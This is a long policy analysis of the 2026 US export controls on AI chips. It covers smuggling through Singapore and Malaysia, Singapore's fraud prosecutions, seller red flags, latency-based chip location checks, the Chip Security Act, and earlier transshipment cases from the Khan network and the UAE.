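Supporters can also point to how quickly Washington closed the gap once it wanted to. BIS released the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. The "interim final" procedure let the Commerce Department skip the usual notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The public has 60 days to comment on a rule already in force. By contrast, Resolution 1540 is more than 20 years old and still depends largely on what governments report about themselves. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House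 Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing gaps that China had used "for years".

Washington can also loosen controls as quickly as it tightens them. Within two years it published a worldwide licence requirement and abandoned it, restricted the H20 and then allowed its sale, and extended the Entity List to affiliates and then suspended the extension. Trade talks and lobbying influence these decisions, as does evidence about smuggling. If one government does all the enforcing, no other government compensates when it relaxes its controls.

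The origins of the November rule add to the doubt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This could mean that the White House was finally taking the problem seriously, or that it did not trust BIS, which has to enforce the rule.

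Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments used by Chinese companies. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion do not know whether BIS will treat their old contracts as violations.

### What it costs allies and the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, accepted that export controls are an important tool of national security in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, filed a month before the rule's rescission (Semiconductor Industry Association 2025). Its members disagree with Washington over which sales the controls should cover. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

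Some of the protest was about favouritism. SemiAnalysis called the Diffusion Rule "unabashedly nationalistic" and judged that it would give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign competitors. It also thought the rule endangered the business of many companies building data centres in the countries with allocations. The November rule creates a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Microsoft can send servers to Johor as long as it reports regularly, while a Malaysian company building next door has to apply for a licence and wait. This difference exists because Washington trusts the firms it can punish, and it burdens Malaysian companies even when their customers are honest.

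The early effects went beyond suspect buyers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of SemiAnalysis's work, reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It is hard to say how much of this is a cost, because some of the business presumably served the Chinese companies the rule was meant to stop, and some of the delay may end when BIS grants licences.

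In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis wrote that they strongly believe in some restrictions but that badly designed ones damage American interests. They expect more restrictions, since a bill on remote access had already passed the House. They also think Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad, because the threshold of 758 chips would make running models abroad easier than training them there.

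The longer-term worry is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Washington can police this trade because nearly everyone who wants the best chips needs American technology. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur that waits months for a licence has a reason to try Chinese accelerators, even if they are slower, and BIS would have far less control over those.

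## The hub governments' case for enforcing only their own laws

Singapore and Malaysia accept that Washington may decide what American companies sell, but not that their own police and customs officers must enforce its decisions. Ministers in both countries say they enforce their own laws and the controls that states have agreed on jointly, and that the American limits on AI chips do not belong to either group. They also say they do not want smugglers to use their ports.

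Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in Canberra on 24 November 2026 that "we do not enforce America's export controls", but that he did not want companies to treat Singapore as a "conduit" for getting round them. He was speaking hours after Washington moved to put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, on the Entity List. He added that the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", as Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. American agents need Singapore's consent to inspect a warehouse there, and the prime minister was in effect offering it.

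Malaysia's trade ministry took a similar line on 4 March 2025, after Singapore disclosed that suspect servers had gone to Malaysia. It said Malaysia honours multilaterally agreed rules but keeps "a neutral position on unilateral sanctions", according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*. The ministry also advised companies to be aware of other countries' controls and said it opposed anyone who tried to circumvent them. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said more bluntly in November 2026, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

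The evidence for the UAE's position comes mostly from its conduct. It has praised the work on Resolution 1540 at the UN, but it long resisted American pressure over Mayrow General Trading. This fits the same view of a hub's obligations to the UN and to Washington, but it could equally reflect reluctance to close a local business. The UAE has also had less reason to make this argument about chips, since chip sales to the UAE already needed an American licence.

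### Agreed lists and one country's list

Singapore's main export control statute is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, whose control list follows those of four supplier regimes, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, offences under the Act can include exporting or transshipping listed goods without a permit, giving false documents and brokering without registration. Customs officers would have grounds to hold Khan's centrifuge casings if they were sent through Singapore today.

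The ministry puts the American chip limits in a different category. Its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* calls them unilateral and says that Singapore "currently" has no legal obligation to enforce such measures. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, explained to parliament on 18 February 2025 that any of about 200 countries could pass export measures of its own, so Singapore could not be obliged to enforce them all (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

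Balakrishnan's argument shows that Singapore has no duty to enforce every foreign list, but it doesn't rule out adopting one, and nobody is asking Singapore to adopt them all. The more practical worry is that China also has export controls and trades heavily with Singapore. If Singapore enforced Washington's list, it would find it hard to refuse a similar request from Beijing. The American list also changes quickly. If Singapore had copied the H20 restriction into law in April 2025, it would have been out of step with Washington by July.

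Singapore warns companies about foreign export controls. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls, describes a government advisory that specifically mentioned other countries' limits on advanced semiconductors. American and Singaporean agencies have also briefed companies together. But ignoring the advice does not break Singaporean law. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament in April 2026 that Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

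### What Singapore's prosecutors have charged

Singapore's one large set of chip cases therefore contains no charge of breaking American controls. The cases began with an anonymous tip. Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and charged three men with fraud the next day. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Shanmugam said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had gone any further, and would say only that they might contain Nvidia chips.

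By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud; three counts of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Eight counts of fraud; one of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Eight counts of fraud; one of money laundering |
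| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | Two counts of fraud; one of fraudulent trading; two lesser charges |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 counts over 917 servers |

The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The Singapore Police Force alleges in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) that, between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of Aperia's companies would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. The alleged crime is lying to the suppliers, who are the alleged victims. American law is only background to the charges, as it is presumably why the suppliers wanted to know who would use the machines.

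Prosecutors say that Wei put about S$38 million from the fraud towards a house worth S$55 million (roughly $43 million), which the police have barred him from selling. The police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The latest defendant, Shi, is charged with consenting to money laundering by his two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), and not with lying to a supplier. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, one for each charge. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. At the price per server in the EarthMade indictment, 917 servers would cost about $260 million, but this is a rough estimate because the models may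 have been different.

No court has yet tested any of this at trial. Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026. Lim and Woon had not said how they would plead, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report (2026).

### Where a fraud charge works and where it fails

To convict on a fraud charge, Singapore's prosecutors have to prove that the defendants dishonestly told a supplier something false. They do not have to show that the servers reached China or that anyone broke an American rule, both of which would be difficult to prove.

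The charge also suits the way Singapore's companies trade. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won't allow circumvention* (Tham, 2026) reports that in 2025 about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from sales billed to Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of its chips were used there. Most of the other chips billed there never entered the country. Customs officers in Singapore cannot open a crate that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia, but a manager who lies to the supplier from an office in Singapore has still made the false statement there. The charges against Shi go further because they treat the servers as the proceeds of a crime. Anyone in Singapore who buys such servers with good reason to suspect their origin can face prosecution, even if they never spoke to Dell.

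In 2004, a Malaysian prosecutor could perhaps have used a similar law against Tahir for lying to SCOPE about who wanted the centrifuge parts.

A fraud charge fails when nobody lies. A trader might truthfully tell a supplier that he resells servers to anyone who pays, and the supplier might sell to him anyway. If he then sells them to a Malaysian company that sends them to Shenzhen, American prosecutors may have a case against him, but Singapore's have no fraud to charge. A trader who meant to run the servers himself and later accepted a better offer is almost as safe from a fraud charge in Singapore, since prosecutors would have to show that he intended to resell when he placed the order.

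Fraud is harder to prove when the supplier is dishonest. Shanmugam defined fraud as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. A sales manager who approves an order knowing that the servers are going to China has not been deceived, so prosecutors would need to find someone else in the company who was, as American prosecutors did with Supermicro's compliance staff.

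Remote access usually involves no false statement either. A data centre that openly rents its servers to a Chinese company has not misled the supplier about where the servers are or who owns them, though it may have misled the supplier about its customers if it promised not to take Chinese companies.

Even when a company has lied, the proof may be abroad. The Aperia companies' statements were false if they meant somebody else to use the servers, and the best evidence of that may be in Malaysian warehouses or the suppliers' files. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information. He also said that every country in the chain would have to enforce its own laws, because none could deal with the trade alone.

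### What Malaysia stands to lose

Malaysia has much more money at stake than Singapore in chips that stay in the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that the government approved RM95.8 billion (roughly $23 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of all approved investment. In 2021 it approved RM1.25 billion, or 0.4 per cent. Approved projects do not always get built, but few governments would risk an industry growing that fast without a strong reason.

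Much of the industry depends on Chinese customers. People in the business estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The figure is only an estimate because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

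Investors became alarmed in the second week of November 2026, before BIS had published its new rule. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm had Megaspeed as a customer, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in a few days. One banker said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States had begun to investigate it.

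The stake therefore gives the Malaysian government a reason to avoid strict checks on Chinese customers, since the industry would lose business that was lawful until November. But the industry could also lose its supply of American chips if checks on diversion are lax. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, seemed to be trying to satisfy both sides when he said on 13 November that Malaysia was a trading nation that welcomed investment and wanted companies to follow the rules.

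Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage a fall in transshipment volumes and that he was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. Those users need Washington's goodwill, so the government has a reason to prosecute people like Wei whatever it thinks of American law.

### Whether the principle is a cover for trade

Some American politicians doubt that the hubs are trying to stop diversion. In January 2025 members of Congress singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser, and urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. They could reasonably cite what has emerged since. The alleged Aperia fraud lasted 15 months, and the police learned of it from an anonymous tip. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's local arm was not under investigation, partly because no foreign authority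 had formally asked. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared anyone and was checking customs records.

The main reply is that a government needs evidence to convict people. The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), an opinion article by Chee Wee Kiong, argues that newspaper reports are not enough. Chee writes that Singapore asked suppliers, the US Justice Department and the FBI for information about the wider chain of transactions and did not get what it needed. Lawrence Wong said much the same in Canberra. Three weeks after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, Shanmugam told parliament that Washington had not shared any information about Singaporean involvement in the case.

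This is a good answer to the complaint that prosecutors let suspects go. The Singaporean charges also seem unlikely to be for show, since they carry long sentences and have tied up a S$55 million house. They fit a government that dislikes being lied to better than one indifferent to the trade.

But due process limits only what prosecutors can do with existing laws, and does not explain why a legislature leaves honest sales of AI chips to China outside those laws. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate, though he did not rule out changing them. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, so a hub can control these goods under its own law without agreeing to enforce another country's.

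## The case for making sellers and the chips themselves do the checking

Malaysia's export permit requirement stops a smuggler only if he applies for a permit or an officer opens his crate. Singapore's port alone handles more than 40 million standard containers a year, and a single AI server, which fits on a pallet, can cost more than $250,000. Some American lawmakers and campaigners think neither police in the hubs nor American agents will ever be able to track every shipment. They want the companies that make and sell the chips to check their customers, and each chip to be built so that its location can be verified.

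### What American law expects a seller to know

Until November 2026, whether a seller needed a licence for a Malaysian buyer usually depended on what it knew about where the server would go next. The export regulations, as quoted by NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them.

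The regulations have used this high-probability test since 1996. A similar test applies to American companies that bribe foreign officials through agents, whom the companies would also rather not question. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but it kept the high-probability test. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the seller broke the law wilfully, so the broad definition probably matters most in civil cases.

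On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 red flags for exporters. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a customer whose orders grew sharply after that date, a home address, a company with almost no presence online, and delivery to a freight forwarder. Sellers should also be wary of a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers, and of a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not Chinese.

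BIS also recommended that sellers check when a customer was founded and who owns it, and get a signed statement of the end use. Sellers should visit the data centre or send an independent auditor. Sites that can run more than ten megawatts of AI servers deserve extra scrutiny. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about ten kilowatts, so ten megawatts would power roughly 8,000 H100s. That is more than ten times the number that has required a licence for Chinese customers since November 2026.

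A red flag does not forbid a sale, but a seller who ignores several will struggle to deny knowledge later. BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind". The law firm Hughes Hubbard thought the guidance and a policy statement issued the same day laid the groundwork for more cases based on the high-probability test.

The American cases suggest that the flags are well chosen. An estate agency buying A100s, as in the Janford case, should have worried any seller, and Supermicro's compliance staff were worried about whether Company-1 had room for its servers. But the alleged conspirators responded with false leases, a friendly auditor and dummy servers, so a customer willing to forge documents and stage a warehouse can get past most of these checks. The flags also catch honest firms, since many new data-centre companies in Johor would raise the first one simply because they are new.

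### Nvidia's rules for cloud companies

Nvidia has gone further with neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relays the Financial Times's account that Nvidia told partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The rule applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. An unwritten rule is hard for outsiders to audit, and this one was also generous. A company with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the 758 that now trigger the licence requirement. Even so, Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a complaint that the rule would "definitely hurt business".

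By the end of November Nvidia was also asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's computing needs before allocating any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information and adds that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Demand still exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refuses may get no chips. Nvidia would lose much of this power if chips became plentiful.

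Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have become stricter than Nvidia and will not supply a neocloud that rents any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The American rule allows smaller rentals without a licence, so these sellers are turning away some lawful business to be safe. The crackdown has also put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Nvidia can question its own customers, but it has much less control over who buys from them.

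Sellers also profit from the sales they are supposed to question, and their compliance staff can do little if executives are helping the buyer, as prosecutors in New York and Taiwan allege.

### What earlier suppliers could have noticed

The managers of SCOPE, Khan's Malaysian factory, had some reason to be suspicious, because their consultant kept taking the drawings away. Under the American definition, a prosecutor could have argued that they had avoided finding out what they were making. But even Malaysia's nuclear experts did not recognise the parts.

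The German supplier of flow meters for Pakistan had fewer warning signs, because the doctored orders named a real South African company whose history, address and line of business all looked right. Few of BIS's red flags would have applied. The American companies whose electronics went to Iran through Mayrow in Dubai, and later through Vast Solution in Malaysia, probably had few warning signs either, since it is not unusual for a trading company to order components.

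Nvidia has much better grounds for suspicion than sellers of centrifuge parts had. It knows what its chips can do and that Chinese companies want the ones they cannot lawfully buy. It can also cut off a suspect customer, whereas Khan's associates could often find another supplier. A duty on sellers to check their customers therefore makes more sense for AI chips than it would have for centrifuge parts, although Nvidia still relies mostly on the buyer for information about a distant warehouse.

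### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification would check the chip directly. Suppose a data centre in Johor declares that it owns a particular chip. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and records how long the reply took.

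Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so a chip that answers in *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. A chip that replies in 5 ms is therefore within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 ms to answer a signal sent from Singapore by fibre.

| Fastest reply to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance by fibre | What it tells the server |
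|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore, Johor or nearby |
| 5 ms | 500 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Bangkok |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | It could just be on Hainan, in the far south of China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | It could be in Shenzhen |

It is hard to make a chip seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Even a straight-line radio link between Shenzhen and Singapore, at 300 km per millisecond, would take more than 17 ms for the round trip. Relaying the question through a machine in Singapore does not help, because the chip that holds the key still has to produce the reply.

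Other delays only make a chip seem farther away. Cables do not run straight, routers delay traffic, and every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the limit. The server can reduce the error by sending many requests and keeping the fastest reply. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the connection is bad.

The method suits Malaysia and Singapore, which are far from China. It works less well in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip responded within about 1.5 ms.

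It also cannot show who is using a chip, so a server in Johor that works all day for a company in Shanghai would pass every test. It cannot find a chip that never responds because its owner has unplugged it, blocked the connection or moved it to China. If someone copied a chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

### Nvidia's own software

In 2025, Nvidia introduced optional location software for customers, which Wccftech reported could show the country where a chip was running. Nvidia released the current service, Fleet Intelligence, free of charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service also monitors the chips' health and checks them for tampering. It estimates location from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires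 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and it is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both the chief executive and the board.

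Under the new requirement, a trader who claimed to be buying servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did, might not count as a neocloud and so might not have to install anything.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put such a duty into law. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had unsealed the Supermicro indictment a week earlier, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

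The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department can choose the kind of mechanism and does not have to require location pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and pings among the options. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government about possible diversion.

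This flexibility could weaken the law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged relabelling of dummy servers shortly before a Commerce Department check shows the worry is realistic. An attestation is weaker still, because a smuggler could forge it. Of the three options, only pings test the chip itself without warning its owner.

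By July 2026 senators planned to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. It would also address remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment.

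Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to let all three join the defence bill. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed and that lawmakers expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by 4 December. In May the Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling to BIS, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Singapore's chip cases began with an anonymous tip, so rewards may be as useful as tracking.

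### Objections from Nvidia, its customers and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, though never in writing. Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, noted that Nvidia did not respond. Nvidia has since made its own tracking service compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking cannot work but does not prove that the service would work against an owner who tries to deceive it.

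Security and trust are more serious problems. A foreign buyer may fear that a chip able to report its location could also leak data, or shut down on an order from Washington. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

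That reply is convincing for a simple ping, which needs only a signature and a time, not access to what a customer is computing. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which collects far more about each machine. Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the server and keeps the records, in practice an American company answering to American auditors. China already bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so its objections may cost Nvidia little there. Doubts in Malaysia or the UAE would matter more, because data centres there can still buy the best chips.

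The main burden on honest buyers is probably delay. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, as saying that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He said customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but that he would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

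His offer fits the campaigners' best argument. The Action Fund says BIS must now either restrict exports broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more sales. This is plausible if the fear is that servers will be moved out of Johor, but knowing where chips are does not help BIS decide whether to approve a data centre whose customers may be Chinese.

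Chips already abroad are the hardest problem. The committee's text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not reach a server that has stayed in Johor since 2024, and it could do little about one already in Shenzhen. Nvidia's software can run on chips already in use, but smugglers have no reason to install it. Investigators could still narrow the search by elimination. If owners registered 950,000 of a million chips sold abroad, investigators would have 50,000 left to ask about. Some of those would be broken or in storage, and investigators would still have to visit the buildings where the chips were supposed to be to find out which.

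## Whether new laws changed the UAE and Malaysia

Malaysia's government has no list of the chips imported into the country, so it could not search for missing ones by elimination. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). Malaysia's export control law was 16 years old by then, and the UAE's was 19. Neither country had such a law when Khan's parts passed through, so their record since then tests whether better national law makes hubs safer. Officials in both countries have used their new powers to stop cargo, but they seem to have acted mostly when Washington made a specific threat.

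### The 2007 threat and the Emirati law

After President Bush exposed the Dubai end of the Khan network in February 2004, the UAE first joined several American programmes. In December 2004 it agreed to let American customs officers work in Dubai under the Container Security Initiative. In 2005 Dubai joined a scheme to detect radioactive material in ports, and in 2006 the UAE joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to intercept weapons shipments. Neither port scheme would have caught the parts for Libya, because the American officers were looking for dangerous cargo bound for the United States and aluminium centrifuge casings are not radioactive.

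On 26 February 2007 BIS proposed a new category in its regulations, Country Group C, for "destinations of diversion concern". In its *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007), the Wisconsin Project urged BIS to put the UAE among the first countries in the group. It wanted BIS to require licences for more goods going to those countries, review the applications more strictly and check end users more often. It also thought a listing "may prompt" the UAE to move towards its own controls.

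The UAE acted before BIS could list it in Group C. It closed Mayrow General Trading in March, and in August it enacted a law on exports and re-exports of military equipment, chemical and biological materials, and dual-use goods. BIS never put any country in the group.

This order of events and the failure of earlier complaints both suggest that the threat worked. In 2003 Emirati customs officials let 66 high-speed electrical switches, of a kind that can detonate nuclear weapons, go on to a Pakistani businessman despite Washington's protests, according to a newspaper article that the Wisconsin Project attached to its comments. Washington then spent two years complaining about Mayrow. The complaints did Dubai no harm, but a listing would have delayed the American goods that its traders resell, and the UAE was the largest market for American exports in the Middle East.

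But a law covering so many kinds of goods may take more than six months to draft, so Emirati officials may have started before BIS published its proposal. If so, they might have been carrying out Resolution 1540 or trying to repair Dubai's reputation.

### What changed in Dubai

Bryan Early, a political scientist who studied the law for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2009, found that the UAE government had made little visible progress in carrying it out. According to the Wisconsin Project's chronology of Emirati trade, the committee meant to strengthen the law's implementation first met in May 2009, 21 months after the law passed.

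Emirati officers had nevertheless begun to stop cargo. The chronology lists five cases between March 2008 and July 2009:

- 240 kg of zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel
- specialised aluminium tubes from Malaysia
- titanium sheets from China, bound for Iran
- aluminium sheets from China, suitable for ballistic missiles
- North Korean military goods bound for Iran on the ship *ANL Australia*

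All the cases except the North Korean cargo came before the committee first met, so the decision to act probably mattered more than the new enforcement system. Emirati officers held the Chinese aluminium sheets on the basis of American intelligence, whereas in 2003 officers had let the switches go despite an American protest. This is the clearest sign of change in the Emirati record, although it rests on one case from each period.

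The trade continued despite the law. From December 2007, Jirair Avanessian sent Iran at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment, which can be used to enrich uranium, through a free zone in the UAE. That is more than the five shipments that Emirati officers stopped. He listed the UAE as the final destination. Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani, sent nuclear-related goods to Pakistan through the UAE from 2005 until March 2010, two and a half years after the law. His customers included the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Another group used a Dubai company in a scheme to supply Iran with more than 105,000 parts between October 2007 and June 2011.

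The chronology includes more than a dozen schemes that began after the UAE's law, nearly all of them for Iran. American prosecutors brought most of the resulting cases. This imbalance looks larger than it is because American courts publish their papers, while a case that the Emirati authorities handled quietly would be hard to find. But Avanessian did exactly what the UAE's law was meant to catch, and he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2010.

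The chronology runs to February 2017 but lists no Emirati seizure of goods after July 2009. Smugglers may have learned to avoid the officers, or newspapers may have stopped covering seizures. The gap would also be expected if officials had acted to keep the UAE out of Group C and relaxed once BIS dropped the idea.

### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia took six years to legislate, and traders kept using the country in the meantime. Vast Solution took over much of Mayrow's business in 2007, and the aluminium tubes that Emirati officers impounded in August 2008 had come from Malaysia. The lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill in April 2010, days before the prime minister, Najib Razak, went to Washington for President Obama's nuclear security summit. The Act requires permits to export listed goods or to move them through Malaysia. It also regulates brokers, roughly the role Tahir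 played.

The Act's list did not cover AI chips, but its catch-all control let the trade ministry regulate them without going back to parliament. On 14 July 2025 the ministry began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Without the Act, which Malaysia passed after the Khan affair, ministers would have needed months or years to do this.

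Both the Associated Press, in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), and Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), attribute the permits to pressure from Washington. The wording of the requirement supports this, because it covers only American chips. A government worried mainly about weapons would have controlled chips by their performance, since a fast chip is equally useful to a weapons designer whichever country it comes from. The ministry had described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions four months earlier, and a week before the announcement President Trump had threatened the country with a 25 per cent tariff.

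The police were already investigating under the Act, having opened a case as soon as American allegations surfaced, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). They wanted to find out whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit point and whether local proxy companies were involved. The central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs joined the investigation. After 19 months, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, called it "very complex" and mentioned no charges.

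Customs officers have produced more results. On 15 October 2026 they found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), in a shipment in the free zone at the country's main airport. The servers were declared as electric components and were passing from one Asian country to another without the required permit. At about $407,000 each, they cost far more than the servers in the EarthMade case and were probably newer models. The airport's customs director linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers in the same zone.

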